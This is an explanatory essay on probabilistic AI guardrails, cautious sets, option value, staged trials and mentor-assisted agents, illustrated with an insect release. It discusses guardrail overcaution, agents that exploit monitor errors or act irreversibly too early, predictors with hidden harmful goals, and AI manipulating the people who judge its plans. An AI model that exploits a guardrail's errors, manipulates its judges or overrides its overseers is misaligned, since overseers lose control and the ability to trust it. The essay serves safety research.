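The predictor's probabilities can be turned into three answers. It returns "True" if the probability is close enough to 1, "False" if it is close enough to 0, and "Unknown" otherwise. The design aims for what Bengio and colleagues call epistemic caution, which means that the AI should almost never be confident when an ideal reasoner with the same data and prior would not be. For a tolerance ρ, the AI fails on a question if

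- it gives a probability above 1 − ρ/2 and the ideal one is below 1 − ρ, or
- it gives a probability below ρ/2 and the ideal one is above ρ.

With ρ = 2%, the AI fails if it reports a risk of lasting damage below 1% when the data support a risk above 2%. But reporting one in a million when the data support 1.5% doesn't count as a failure. An overseer who worries about rare disasters therefore needs a much smaller ρ.

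Bengio and colleagues prove that the share of failures shrinks toward zero as training continues, but they assume most of this result. Every failure requires a gap of more than ρ/2 between the AI's probability and the ideal one, and they assume that training eventually closes such gaps on nearly all questions. They acknowledge that the AI may still be overconfident on rare questions, much as a well-established scientific theory can fail when tested under new conditions. A plan unlike any tried before may well raise such a question.

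If designers know how large the AI's errors usually are, they can add a safety margin. For example, if its probabilities are nearly always within 0.2 percentage points of the ideal ones, a guardrail with a 1% limit should approve only plans with a reported risk below 0.8%. However, Bengio and colleagues leave measuring the errors caused by limited computing power to future work.

### Comparing an answer with silence

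The 2024 guardrail compares each action's risk with a fixed limit. The 2026 version looks at how much an answer would add to the risk. Let *p* be the probability of harm if the system releases the answer and *q* the probability if it stays silent. The system withholds the answer if

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) − ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)) ≥ *a*

Each term on the left is the log-odds of harm, and *a* is the largest increase that the designer will accept. (The paper calls this limit α too, but it has nothing to do with the α of the cautious set.)

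With *a* = 0.1, an answer must raise the odds of harm by less than about 10.5%. If the risk of harm is 10% when the system stays silent, it can release an answer that raises the risk to 10.9%. If the risk is one in a billion when it stays silent, it can't release an answer that raises the risk to two in a billion, because doubling the odds adds 0.69 to the log-odds, which is more than *a*. The first increase in risk is about nine million times as large as the second.

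The table compares this limit with the insect's break-even risk, treating silence as a refusal to release the insect.

| Risk if the system stays silent | Highest risk allowed with *a* = 0.1 | Break-even risk for the insect |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% | 1.1% |
| 3% | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 10.9% | 10.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 50.5% |

The log-odds rule agrees with the expected values when the baseline is about 10%. At lower baselines it blocks some releases worth approving, and at higher baselines it allows some that aren't. The strictness at low baselines makes sense for catastrophes such as AI systems escaping human control, where even a small increase in risk may be unacceptable, but it makes less sense for a moderate harm that people could repair.

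The rule could also be weaker for very rare harms, because Bengio and colleagues round any probability below some small number ε up to ε to keep the log-odds finite. If ε is one in a million, then one in a billion and two in a billion both become one in a million, and the increase doesn't affect the guardrail. The designer therefore has to set ε well below any risk that matters.

### What the guarantees leave out

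Both papers assume that the true theory is among those the AI considers. The 2024 paper uses a coin to show what can happen when this assumption fails. Suppose the coin is fair, but the AI considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time and that it lands heads 30% of the time. Getting 55 heads in 100 tosses would be unremarkable, but it would make the odds almost 4,800 to 1 in favor of the 70% theory. Later tosses can make the AI just as sure of the 30% theory, and it will keep swinging between the two however much data it collects.

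The 2026 paper defends the assumption by noting that its theories can use any combination of ordinary language, mathematics and computer code, which covers every known scientific model. That makes it plausible that the true theory is on the list. But as the list grows, the true theory's prior weight tends to shrink, and α has to shrink with it.

An AI can also reason perfectly from data that don't contain the answer. *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, by Bengio and colleagues, points out that more computing power brings the AI's probabilities closer to the ideal ones without requiring unlimited data. This is an advantage, since many people expect AI to become more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. But the ideal probabilities reflect only what the data support. Suppose two theories agree about the insect until year ten, when one predicts that it will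 start eating native beetles. Data from the first season multiply both theories' weights by the same number, so the AI can't learn from them which theory is right. The paper says explicitly that its theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to recognize a danger.

The cautious set at least handles this kind of ignorance sensibly. Any early observation that counts against the harmful theory counts equally against its harmless twin, so if α is small enough, the harmful theory stays in the set and the guardrail keeps blocking the release.

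The log-odds rule assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues say that designers need a separate analysis wherever silence carries risks of its own. The rule does include those risks when calculating *q*, so it would allow an insect with a 2% risk if refusal meant using a pesticide with a 3% risk. But the rule can only block answers, so if it blocks every recommendation during an outbreak of crop disease, somebody still has to decide what to do.

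A series of acceptable answers may also add up to an unacceptable risk. If 50 answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.09, each one stays under a limit of 0.1. If their effects add up, the total increase is 4.5, enough to turn a 0.1% risk into 8.3%. Bengio and colleagues therefore need a second limit, on the total, and they assume separately that the system stays within it. They suggest dividing a risk budget among the answers but don't work out how. Measuring the average harm per step would not help, because harmless steps can dilute one harmful action, as *G-CARB* (2026) shows.

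The main safety theorem of the 2026 paper is about a different danger, a predictor that works toward a harmful goal of its own. The upper limit on the chance of ending up with one is the fraction of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar errors, multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase that fraction. If the fraction were one in a billion and the factor were a thousand, the limit would be one in a million. Nobody can currently calculate either number directly.

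Bengio and colleagues expect the fraction to be tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a chatbot seriously harms 100 users over 100 conversational turns each, so a guardrail would have to misjudge 10,000 turns in the same direction. But an insect release can do lasting damage after one wrong approval. LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, acknowledges in *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) that the safety case doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or larger agents built on the predictor.

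### Would such a guardrail ever approve anything?

The 2024 paper lists overcaution as its first open problem. Some simple theories may fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions. In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum discussion of Bengio's original plan, one commenter gives the example of a theory that predicts harm whenever people wouldn't understand what is happening. The commenter doubts that this theory's weight would be very low, so a guardrail that acted on every such theory would block everything new.

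Another commenter replies that some paralysis is acceptable, because an AI that couldn't be trusted with a burning airplane could still invent useful technology, including safer AI. The commenter worries that programmers who get no useful work from the system will keep turning its caution down. In the insect example, raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 lowers the estimated risk from 40% to 0.8% without new evidence. An overseer should insist on fixing α before seeing which plans it would block.

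Inaction is also more harmful if AI systems already run important services, a case that worries one participant in the discussion. An AI that manages a dam's floodgates can't simply stop whenever it finds no action safe enough.

Some critics doubt that all these weights would improve on an ensemble, a handful of separately trained models whose predictions people compare. One argues that training a model is like drawing one theory at random according to the weights. If so, there is about an 82% chance that ten models would all miss the many-species theory (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), whereas a guardrail that used the weights would account for it. The critic accepts that small ensembles can't measure very low probabilities, but expects theories like "harm whenever people are confused" to obscure anything useful at that level. This objection seems strong for theories with a weight of one in 20 million but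 weak for those with a weight of 2%.

A deeper objection is that someone must be able to tell whether a theory predicts harm. A detailed model of an ecosystem may contain no variable for lasting damage, and working out what the model implies in human terms is the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. One reply is that the AI could also consider many definitions of harm and block a plan if any plausible definition counts its outcome as harmful. Critics answer that a list long enough to include the right definition may also include definitions that would block every plan.

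In the vault example, "the diamond is there" and "the camera shows a diamond" fit the data equally well while the camera works. Bengio and colleagues show that with a small enough α, the cautious set will very probably contain both kinds of theory until the recording first fails. If tampering with the camera also counts as harm under the theory about the real diamond, the AI can avoid tampering even though it has never seen an example of it.

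*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* objects that an AI can't find out which causal theory is right by reading alone. Records of past releases, for example, may not separate the insects' effects from existing damage. A reply to the post argues that some useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes come before effects and that people are usually right when they describe causes. These assumptions help with familiar cases but may not be enough for a new insect. But as long as the harmful theory remains in the cautious set, an unresolved causal question leads a guardrail to extra caution rather than a wrong approval.

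*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises the further question of why anyone would use an untrusted AI if its guardrail has to be just as intelligent. Bengio now believes that the honest predictor could itself become a capable agent, according to the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in 2026. That would remove the need for an untrusted one. Wiblin also reports that critics doubt the approach would be as sound in practice as in theory, and fear it will arrive too late to matter.

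The agent that proposes the plans might also learn to exploit the guardrail's mistakes, which would make the optimizer's curse worse. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one of several protections, alongside independent checks and limits on what the agent can access. In their example, an agent proposes a software patch, and the predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The system can then install the patch, withhold it, or require more checks or human approval.

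Passing difficult cases to someone else also reduces the downside of overcaution. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that hands control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty indicates danger. The paper proves that in the long run the agent does about as well per step as the best mentor. It also proves that, while acting on its own, the agent won't cause any given event with a simple enough description until a mentor has caused it. This works only if the mentors are competent, because if a mentor releases a harmful insect, the agent may later do the same.

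## When should "I don't know" lead to a trial, a delay or a request for help?

An overseer who gets an uncertain answer can run a trial, wait or ask an expert before approving or refusing the plan. Doing so may lead to a better decision, but each option has drawbacks and helps only if it could reveal something that would change what the overseer does.

### What a trial is worth

Suppose the AI puts the insect's risk of lasting damage at 2%. Releasing it immediately is worth 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 990 = −10, so an overseer with no other choice would refuse. But the overseer could first release sterile insects, which can't breed, and watch what they eat. Say this trial costs 1 unit, exposes a harmful species 90% of the time and never gives a false alarm. If the overseer releases fertile insects only after a clean result, the whole sequence is worth

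−1 + 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.1 × 990 = 6.82

A clean result lowers the risk from 2% to about 0.2%, well below the break-even level of 1%. Economists call the expected gain from deciding after a result instead of before it the "value of information." For this trial it is 7.82 units, so the overseer should give up no more than that to run it.

Some plans that already pass the 1% threshold are worth testing too.

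| Risk of damage | Release now | Trial first, release if clean | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +9.5 | +8.9 | 0 |
| 0.5% | +5.0 | +8.5 | 0 |
| 2% | −10.0 | +6.8 | 0 |
| 10% | −90.0 | −1.9 | 0 |

The trial is the best choice when the risk is between about 0.11% and 8.3%, a range similar to the one for referring plans to a panel. If a trial is available, the overseer should release the insect without one only when the risk is below about 0.11%, roughly a ninth of the threshold when no trial is available.

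### The choice that an irreversible plan destroys

Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, both from 1974, worked out why irreversible plans should face a stricter test. Henry's example was a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

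The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, part of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, explains the idea with a forest that its owner could clear for farming. If the owner keeps it for now, they will later learn how valuable it is. Keeping it for good is worth 320 in total if it proves valuable and 60 if it doesn't, and clearing it later is worth 140 either way. Suppose the two cases are equally likely and clearing it now is worth 200. Keeping it for good is worth 190 on average, so clearing it now is better if those are the only two options. But an owner who waits can keep the forest if it proves valuable and clear it if it doesn't, which is worth 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230 on average. Because clearing the forest now gives up that choice, it is better than waiting only if it is worth more than 230.

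Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives a general formula. If *K* is the uncertain value of keeping the forest and *C* the value of clearing it later, then

option value = E[max(*K*, *C*)] − max(E[*K*], E[*C*])

where E means the average over what the owner might learn. In the example this is 230 − 190 = 40. It is never negative, because choosing after learning the facts can't be worse on average than choosing before. It is zero if the owner will learn nothing.

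Economists also use "option value" to mean the net gain from waiting instead of acting now, as Traeger (2014) explains in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*. The 40 units are what learning is worth to an owner who has kept the forest. The net gain from keeping it for now instead of clearing it is only 230 − 200 = 30, and an overseer comparing a delay with approval needs this second figure.

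Little evidence exists on how large option values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues (2002), in which option value justified some extra conservation but mattered considerably less than valuing the forests properly. An overseer might likewise gain more from a better estimate of the damage an insect would do. The rule that irreversibility calls for more caution also has exceptions, although *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that it holds more widely than economists had recognized.

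Some AI developers would go further and have an AI give up expected value for safety. *SIGMA* (2026) includes a specification that a model should accept a worse expected outcome for less variance when harm may be irreversible, on the grounds that people can usually revisit missed opportunities but can't undo catastrophes. Where that is true, option value already justifies much of the caution. At a 0.5% risk, for instance, a trial is both safer than immediate release and better on average. The specification makes a difference when no trial is possible. An AI that followed it might then refuse to release the same insect and lose 5 units on average, and the stated reason no longer applies if the opportunity won't return.

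### Ignorance that a trial can't cure

Now suppose the damage takes thirty years to appear, and the sterile trial catches only 5% of harmful species. Releasing the insect after a clean result would make the sequence worth

−1 + 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 0.95 × 990 ≈ −10

A clean result lowers the risk only from 2% to 1.9%, so the overseer should refuse the plan whatever the trial finds, and running the trial wastes a unit. To be worth running, the trial would have to catch at least 56% of harmful species.

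No way of reading the results can get around this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, prove a similar limit for AI agents that handle requests such as canceling a flight reservation. If everything an agent is allowed to look up is the same in two situations, it will act equally often in both until it asks somebody. If what it sees differs slightly, the probability of acting can differ by no more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of seeing any particular set of results. A harmless insect always passes the weak trial and a harmful one passes 95% of the time, so the distance is 5 percentage points. Whatever rule the overseer adopts, harmless insects can be at most 5 points more likely to be approved than harmful ones. With the better trial, the limit is 90 points.

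Even very capable agents face this limit. Zhao and colleagues asked three of the newest Claude and GPT models to cancel a customer's reservation when two reservations matched the customer's name. When the search showed only one and gave no sign of the other, the models canceled it in 93% to 100% of runs. They never canceled it when the search also gave the total number of matches.

A trial therefore works best when rival theories predict different early results, such as what the insect will eat this summer, and not only different adaptations over decades. A trial can also reveal harm that nobody had thought of, which recalculation is unlikely to do. If the Queensland sugar bureau had kept cane toads in an enclosure with native predators, it would probably have quickly discovered that the toads poisoned the predators.

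Before running a trial, the overseer can ask the AI how the result is likely to change its estimate. For the better trial, an honest AI would give a 98.2% chance that its estimate falls to 0.2% and a 1.8% chance that it rises to 100%. These must average out to the present 2%, because an AI that expected its estimate to fall on average should already have lowered it. For the weak trial, it would give a 99.9% chance that the estimate falls only to 1.9%, so that trial isn't worth running.

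The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that delay is better than acting now only if people expect to be better informed later or expect the action to become more beneficial. For example, an overseer could reasonably wait two years, without running a trial, for the results of another country's release. If the AI can't name anything it expects to learn, waiting just postpones the same decision.

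### Approving in stages

Regulators of genetically modified organisms already combine trials with gradual approval. Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), developers should loosen containment and increase the scale of a release one step at a time, and only if the results so far show that the next step is safe. They must field-test a product in ecosystems its use could affect before it goes on sale, then monitor it for delayed and unforeseen effects. The first approval lasts for a fixed period.

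The World Health Organization (WHO) recommends testing genetically modified mosquitoes in four phases. GeneConvene's *What is the WHO recommended phased testing pathway for genetically modified mosquitoes?* explains that the first takes place indoors, in laboratories and small cages. The second uses large outdoor cages or isolated places, and testing moves forward only if the mosquitoes have the desired characteristics. In trials that involve people, an independent board can recommend stopping early, according to the glossary of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021).

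An overseer could approve the insect in the same way, first in a cage, then on an island, then in one valley. Before each stage, the overseer should write down what would stop the plan, such as finding the remains of native beetles in the insects' guts or catching an insect more than 5 kilometers from the site.

The warning signs have to appear while there is still time to act. If people can remove the insect only during its first three years, a sign in year five is too late. Very sensitive signs also cause false alarms. If each monthly check has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of stopping a harmless release within three years is about 30%. That may be acceptable, since wrongly stopping the release loses at most 10 units, while missing a disaster loses 990.

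Starting with a small release gives little protection if the insects can multiply. If their population doubles every year, a release of 1,000 will grow to a million in about ten years. A fixed-term permit has a similar weakness, because the insects keep breeding after it expires. WHO's glossary therefore distinguishes modifications designed to stay in one area from those designed to spread through a whole interbreeding population. The first version of WHO's *Guidance framework for testing of genetically modified mosquitoes* reported that field releases up to then had mainly tested sterile males, which do not bite. Such trials are safe because sterile insects leave no descendants, but this also means the trials can't show what later generations would do. The framework recommended starting tests of self-spreading types in physical confinement.

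### How sure can anyone be of a way back?

People may not know whether they could undo a release. Sunstein (2008) notes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. The forum post on option value suggests a more useful measure, which is how far the effects would fade if people stopped causing them, or how far people could reverse them by trying.

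Software developers can often know in advance whether an action can be undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts an AI agent's actions into those that leave the world unchanged, those that another action exactly undoes, and those that are impossible or impractical to undo. A developer could label every tool this way before an agent uses it. Nobody can label actions involving insects this way in advance, so the AI has to forecast whether they can be undone.

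That forecast can determine the decision. Suppose that if the insect proves harmful, the overseer might be able to remove it in time, at a total loss of 20 units instead of 990. With a 2% risk of harm and an 80% chance that removal would work, release is worth

0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × (0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 990) = 5.52

If removal has only a 40% chance of working, release is worth −2.24. Release breaks even when that chance is about 52%. The overseer should therefore ask the AI how likely removal is to succeed after one year and after five, what it would cost, and whether anyone has removed a similar insect. If the AI answers "between 20% and 90%", the overseer shouldn't treat the plan as reversible.

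When a plan mixes reversible and irreversible steps, their order matters. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) warns that an early irreversible action by an AI agent can limit every later correction. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, describe agents that were told to cancel a flight and book another, and that canceled before finding that no suitable flight was available. The researchers tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks, with one task in each pair where the agent should act and one where it should hold back. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both right in 59.5% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but an overseer should still check that a plan leaves its irreversible steps until last. For instance, farmers shouldn't scrap their spraying equipment until the insect has passed its trials.

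Being able to undo an action can also make an agent less careful. Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older agents a tool for restoring whatever they had canceled or deleted, and agents that had previously held back acted more often. Of the 12 agents that acted when a search indicated a second match, 11 told the user about the doubt at most half the time. The tool is of little use to users who don't know that something may need restoring.

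### What waiting costs

Bernanke (1980), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, argues that waiting should end once further delay would lose more than the information is worth. For the insect with a 0.5% risk, the trial gains about 3.5 units compared with immediate release. If each year of delay loses 1 unit, a three-year trial is still worthwhile, but a four-year trial is not. At a 2% risk, where the alternative is refusal, even a six-year trial would be worthwhile.

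People can die while a plan is delayed. FNIH's *WHO issues new guidance for research on genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021) put deaths from malaria at more than 400,000 a year. If a mosquito release would prevent just 1% of them, about 4,000 people would die for each year that testing delayed it. Testing could still be right, because a harmful release could do more harm than the delay, but the overseer should count those deaths when deciding whether to run a trial.

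Waiting may also do irreversible damage. In the OECD's example of climate change, governments that postpone action avoid spending money they can't get back, but the planet warms in the meantime, which may be irreversible too. If farmers spray a dangerous pesticide while the overseer tests the insect, the pesticide kills some of the native species the trial is supposed to protect. The AI should therefore forecast what will happen during the delay as well as after the release.

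### Learning when to ask

Looking things up or running a trial may not settle a question that somebody else can answer. Zhao and colleagues propose that an agent should act only if it has dealt with each assumption behind the action. It can check the assumption, get the user to settle it, or tell the user about it while the action can still be undone. This works well for a flight reservation, because the customer knows which flight they meant.

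An AI that makes thousands of decisions can't ask about all of them. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, investigate whether it can learn when to ask. In each round, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who demonstrates what they would do. Each action has a payoff μ between 0 and 1, which is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round if none has happened yet. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of these payoffs. The agent's regret after *T* rounds is

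*R* = (μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ*ₜ* for the mentor) − (the same product for the agent)

Multiplying makes this a much harder test than the usual one in machine learning, which a learner passes if its average error falls to zero. Because small risks accumulate over many rounds, as they do over many plans, Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

They assume that advice carries over between similar situations. If the agent copies what the mentor did in a different situation, its payoff differs from that of the mentor's choice for the current situation by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a constant. Even with this assumption, their first theorem shows that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe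 that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section gives no information about the others. With a million rounds, 10,000 sections, 1,000 questions and *L* = 1, the agent has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time. It makes around 450,000 wrong guesses, and each adds about 1 in 40,000 to the risk. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor's is 100%.

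The result is much better if the mentor's behavior follows a pattern that the agent can learn. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, two measures of how many different patterns of answers a class can produce. With VC dimension, the situations must also not be too concentrated. The agent then follows an ordinary learning method and occasionally asks for help at random. It also asks whenever it is considering an action that it hasn't seen the mentor take in a similar enough situation. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the agent's total regret and its rate of asking fall to zero as the number of rounds grows.

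*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends this to agents that must also achieve something. In its "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high rewards forever and another to low rewards forever. An agent can't safely find out which is which by trying them, but a mentor can show it. The paper proves that, under similar conditions, the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while its rate of asking falls to zero.

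According to the paper, the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The agent must detect unfamiliar situations perfectly, which no current method can do. The rate at which the agent asks for help may also fall extremely slowly. If ten numbers describe each situation, the paper's upper limit on that rate halves only when the number of rounds grows by a factor of about four million.

### When the mentor doesn't know either

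These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor. If a mentor approves 100 insect releases that each have a 2% risk of disaster, the chance that all of them are safe is about 13%. An agent that copies this mentor exactly still has zero regret. Plaut and colleagues say in the 2024 paper that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

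There may be no mentor who knows what a plan's effects will be in year thirty. In 1935, the agent designed by Plaut and colleagues would rightly have recognized the cane toad as unfamiliar and asked for help, but it would have reached the scientists who supported the release, and they would have given bad advice. An expert today might also rely on the AI's own analysis, in which case asking adds no independent knowledge.

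The overseer should therefore find out what the person answering knows. A farmer may know that a neighbor has already imported the insect, and citizens can say how much they would give up to protect native species. If an ecologist also answers "I don't know" about year thirty, the AI should record that answer and not press for a guess.

A mentor who can't predict anything can still be safe if a safe action exists. If refusing is harmless, a mentor who always refuses unfamiliar insects is safe, and the agent can learn to do the same. It will then avoid every disaster but also miss every good insect, unless somebody runs trials. But if the alternative is a pesticide that nobody understands either, no mentor can identify a safe choice, and refusing the insect doesn't help.

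## Can overseers approve plans without predicting the distant future?

When no trial or expert can show what a plan will do after thirty years, the overseer could judge it by its nearer-term effects. In the appendices of the ELK report, Christiano and colleagues suggest asking whether a plan keeps people safe and leaves them able to decide later what they want. They don't expect an AI to predict in any detail what people in the distant future will think.

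### One day at a time

Suppose an AI is deciding whether to lock a door tonight. For each option, it predicts how its user will be doing in 24 hours. If the user has eaten in one predicted world and missed a meal in the other, today's user will probably prefer the world with the meal. The user then picks the person they would most trust to make the next choice, from everyone in all the worlds the AI is considering. They will usually pick themselves a day later, but they could pick someone wiser.

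Before it acts, the AI predicts whom that delegate would pick in turn, and repeats this many times. Later delegates would have had longer to learn, so they could judge consequences that today's user doesn't understand. The AI then takes the action it predicts the last delegate would like best. Because the future is uncertain, each delegate actually chooses among probability distributions over people. Christiano and colleagues leave open how to combine the views of different possible delegates.

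They argue that the AI needs to know almost nothing about what distant delegates will want, because nearly all of them will be unhappy if they are powerless. So without forecasting the distant future, the AI can keep people safe and acquire "flexible influence", such as money and other resources that help with many different goals. People can decide how to use this influence once they have worked out what they want.

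The proposal rests on four stated assumptions:

- An AI can fairly easily keep people safe and reasonably happy while it carries out complex plans to gain flexible influence.
- People accept a future in which AI mostly waits for them to work out what is good, and provides the basics in the meantime.
- The AI can do basic reasoning about what people want and what future people will say.
- The people in the chain are basically reasonable.

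Small risks can add up over a long chain of handovers. Thirty years contain about 11,000 daily handovers. If each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of going wrong without anyone noticing, the chance that at least one does is about 10%. At 1 in 10,000, it is about 67%. Christiano and colleagues consider this risk unavoidable because people already take it without AI, since what they do today shapes who will make their decisions tomorrow. That is a fair reply for ordinary life, but a powerful AI could offer people much stranger futures to choose from.

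Overseers who judge plans day by day may also reward the wrong things. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, warns that developers who optimize for users' short-term satisfaction may unintentionally build systems that weaken users' control over their lives in the long term. An overseer who asks only whether people will be content tomorrow could approve plans with the same effect.

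### Keeping up with rivals

The first two assumptions come from an earlier argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) about an AI with goals that people don't share. Christiano supposes that for any strategy the AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of people could use a comparable strategy to gain as much flexible influence. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetric board games, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too.

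If the assumption holds, an honest AI doesn't need to predict further ahead than its rivals. Suppose a rival works out that owning power stations will give it influence in thirty years. An equally capable AI can use the same rough reasoning to buy power stations on people's behalf. If neither AI can predict that far ahead, neither gains an advantage. Christiano and colleagues conclude that an AI has to plan for the far future only if it is competing with AI that seeks power at people's expense. Otherwise it can concentrate on the near term.

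Wei Dai, commenting on the 2019 post, saw a conflict between competing successfully and respecting a user's short-term preferences, because people make mistakes and may not understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano replied that the preference he had in mind was less like "start a car company" and more like "make me money, and keep me in control of it". Dai objected that Christiano seemed to mean narrow preferences when arguing that such an AI was safe, and broad ones when arguing that it could compete. Christiano answered that he meant what people would want after reflection. Another commenter listed six ways a preference can be short-term or long-term, including how far into the future it extends and how much the person has thought about it.

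The dispute matters for oversight because overseers who approve only plans they fully understand may fall behind a rival. If they instead approve any plan that gains flexible influence, they have to trust the AI about what counts as influence.

People may also be at a disadvantage because they want more than power. In a July 2025 talk, *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that values such as beauty or the prevention of suffering might lose to "locust-like" values that favor growth for its own sake, even after researchers have learned to give AI the goals they intend. Suppose people start with 90% of the world's resources and a rival has the rest. People spend some of theirs on things they care about, so their resources grow by 4% a year, while the rival reinvests everything and grows by 5%. People's share would fall to 87% after 30 years and 34% after 300.

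Attack and defense aren't symmetric either, since preventing a pandemic takes different skills from starting one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* adds that AI defending people must obey the law, while hostile AI can break it, and that a decisive win for attackers in one domain could make the whole defense fail. If defenders have an independent 90% chance of holding each of cybersecurity, biosecurity and physical infrastructure, they have a 73% chance of holding all three.

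### Harm that nobody intends

The competitive argument offers little reassurance about the insect. If an honest AI and a hostile one are equally ignorant of how to gain power in year thirty, neither has an advantage over the other. But the native beetles may still die out if nobody knows what the insect will eat, just as cane toads spread across Australia without anyone planning it.

The delegation procedure helps determine whose opinion of the insect's damage should count, but it leaves the probability of damage as uncertain as before. The first delegates see well-fed people and healthy crops. A delegate in year thirty might regret the release, but only if the insect has done lasting damage. If the AI puts the risk of damage between 2% and 40%, it must also put the chance that this delegate will regret the release somewhere in that range.

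The proposal suggests that, by default, the AI can keep the insect in its cage and let wiser people decide later, since no rival is about to seize anything. But if farmers will spray the dangerous pesticide in the meantime, the overseer again needs long-range forecasts to compare the two risks.

The proposal's idea of safety also covers only people. Christiano and colleagues want the AI to keep people alive, healthy and free to develop. The AI would protect beetles, for example, only if some delegate cares about them, and it may be too late by the time one does.

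### "It happened by chance"

The proposal relies on what Christiano and colleagues call narrow elicitation, which requires the reporter to answer only questions that people already understand and that have clear answers. The reporter doesn't have to explain concepts that are new to people.

In one of their examples, Alice asks Bob for a random number between 1 and 10, and he says 7. Neither of them knows that tiny machines in his brain influenced the choice. If Alice asks the reporter why Bob said 7, "chance" is an acceptable answer, because she had no better explanation in mind and may not understand the real one. But if she asked Bob for the capital of France and a machine in a hollowed-out part of his brain produced "Paris", the reporter would be wrong to confirm her belief that he learned the answer at school.

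"Chance" can therefore mean either noise or a clever plan that works in a way people can't follow. Suppose a supplier uses chemistry that no ecologist understands to make the insect change its diet after twenty generations. If the overseer asks why the diet will change, the reporter could say "chance". But it can't use that answer to hide whether the native beetles will still be alive. That question is clear, so if the overseer asks it, the reporter must give the probability it has.

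An overseer can learn more by asking where things came from. Christiano and colleagues describe an AI asked to put a strawberry on a plate. If the AI assembles one from atoms, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. It is much clearer whether somebody picked it from a plant that grew from another strawberry's seed, and so on back to a time before the AI did anything unusual. For the insect, the overseer could ask whether the whole shipment descends from wild stock, with no alteration along the way. The answer would expose the supplier's interference even if nobody could explain how it worked.

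### Changing the judges

A plan can also succeed by changing the people who will judge it. For example, a brilliant marketer who wants the world to contain as many paperclips as possible might choose a ten-second advertisement that leads a viewer, five years later, to decide that paperclips are wonderful and devote their life to making them. Nothing would look wrong on any single day, and the viewer would later approve of the result.

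Christiano and colleagues rely on such manipulation being rare, so the AI doesn't have to recognize it. Somebody has to choose the advertisement very carefully, and the viewer could have watched many others that seemed just as good at the time. Suppose there are 1,000 such advertisements. After watching any one of 999 of them, the viewer would rate a world full of paperclips at −10, but after watching the remaining one, the viewer would rate it at +100. The average rating is −9.89, so an AI that uses the average will try to prevent the paperclip outcome without knowing how the advertisement works.

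To do this, the AI has to predict what would have happened if the marketer had chosen differently. Christiano and colleagues think it may be able to, but are far from certain. Averaging also works only if manipulation is uncommon. If skilled marketers are at work in every future the AI considers, they will have chosen even the average viewer's views.

It also matters whether people judge a plan before or after it happens. Suppose the overseer approves the insect release if people in year thirty are predicted to be glad of it. The company that sells the insect could then gain approval by planning a campaign to persuade people they never needed beetles. The campaign doesn't help if people today judge the predicted future themselves. But a future with new technology and customs may be so strange that they can't tell whether it is good. They will then be tempted to rely on how happy its inhabitants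 say they are, and the campaign works again.

One remedy is to have people in one predicted future judge another. Christiano and colleagues call for this separation because an AI could find it much easier to make people happy with a poor result than to achieve a good one. People from a future without the insect would judge the future with it, so the company would gain nothing by persuading the people who live with the insect. But the judges may have different values from everyone in the world they are judging.

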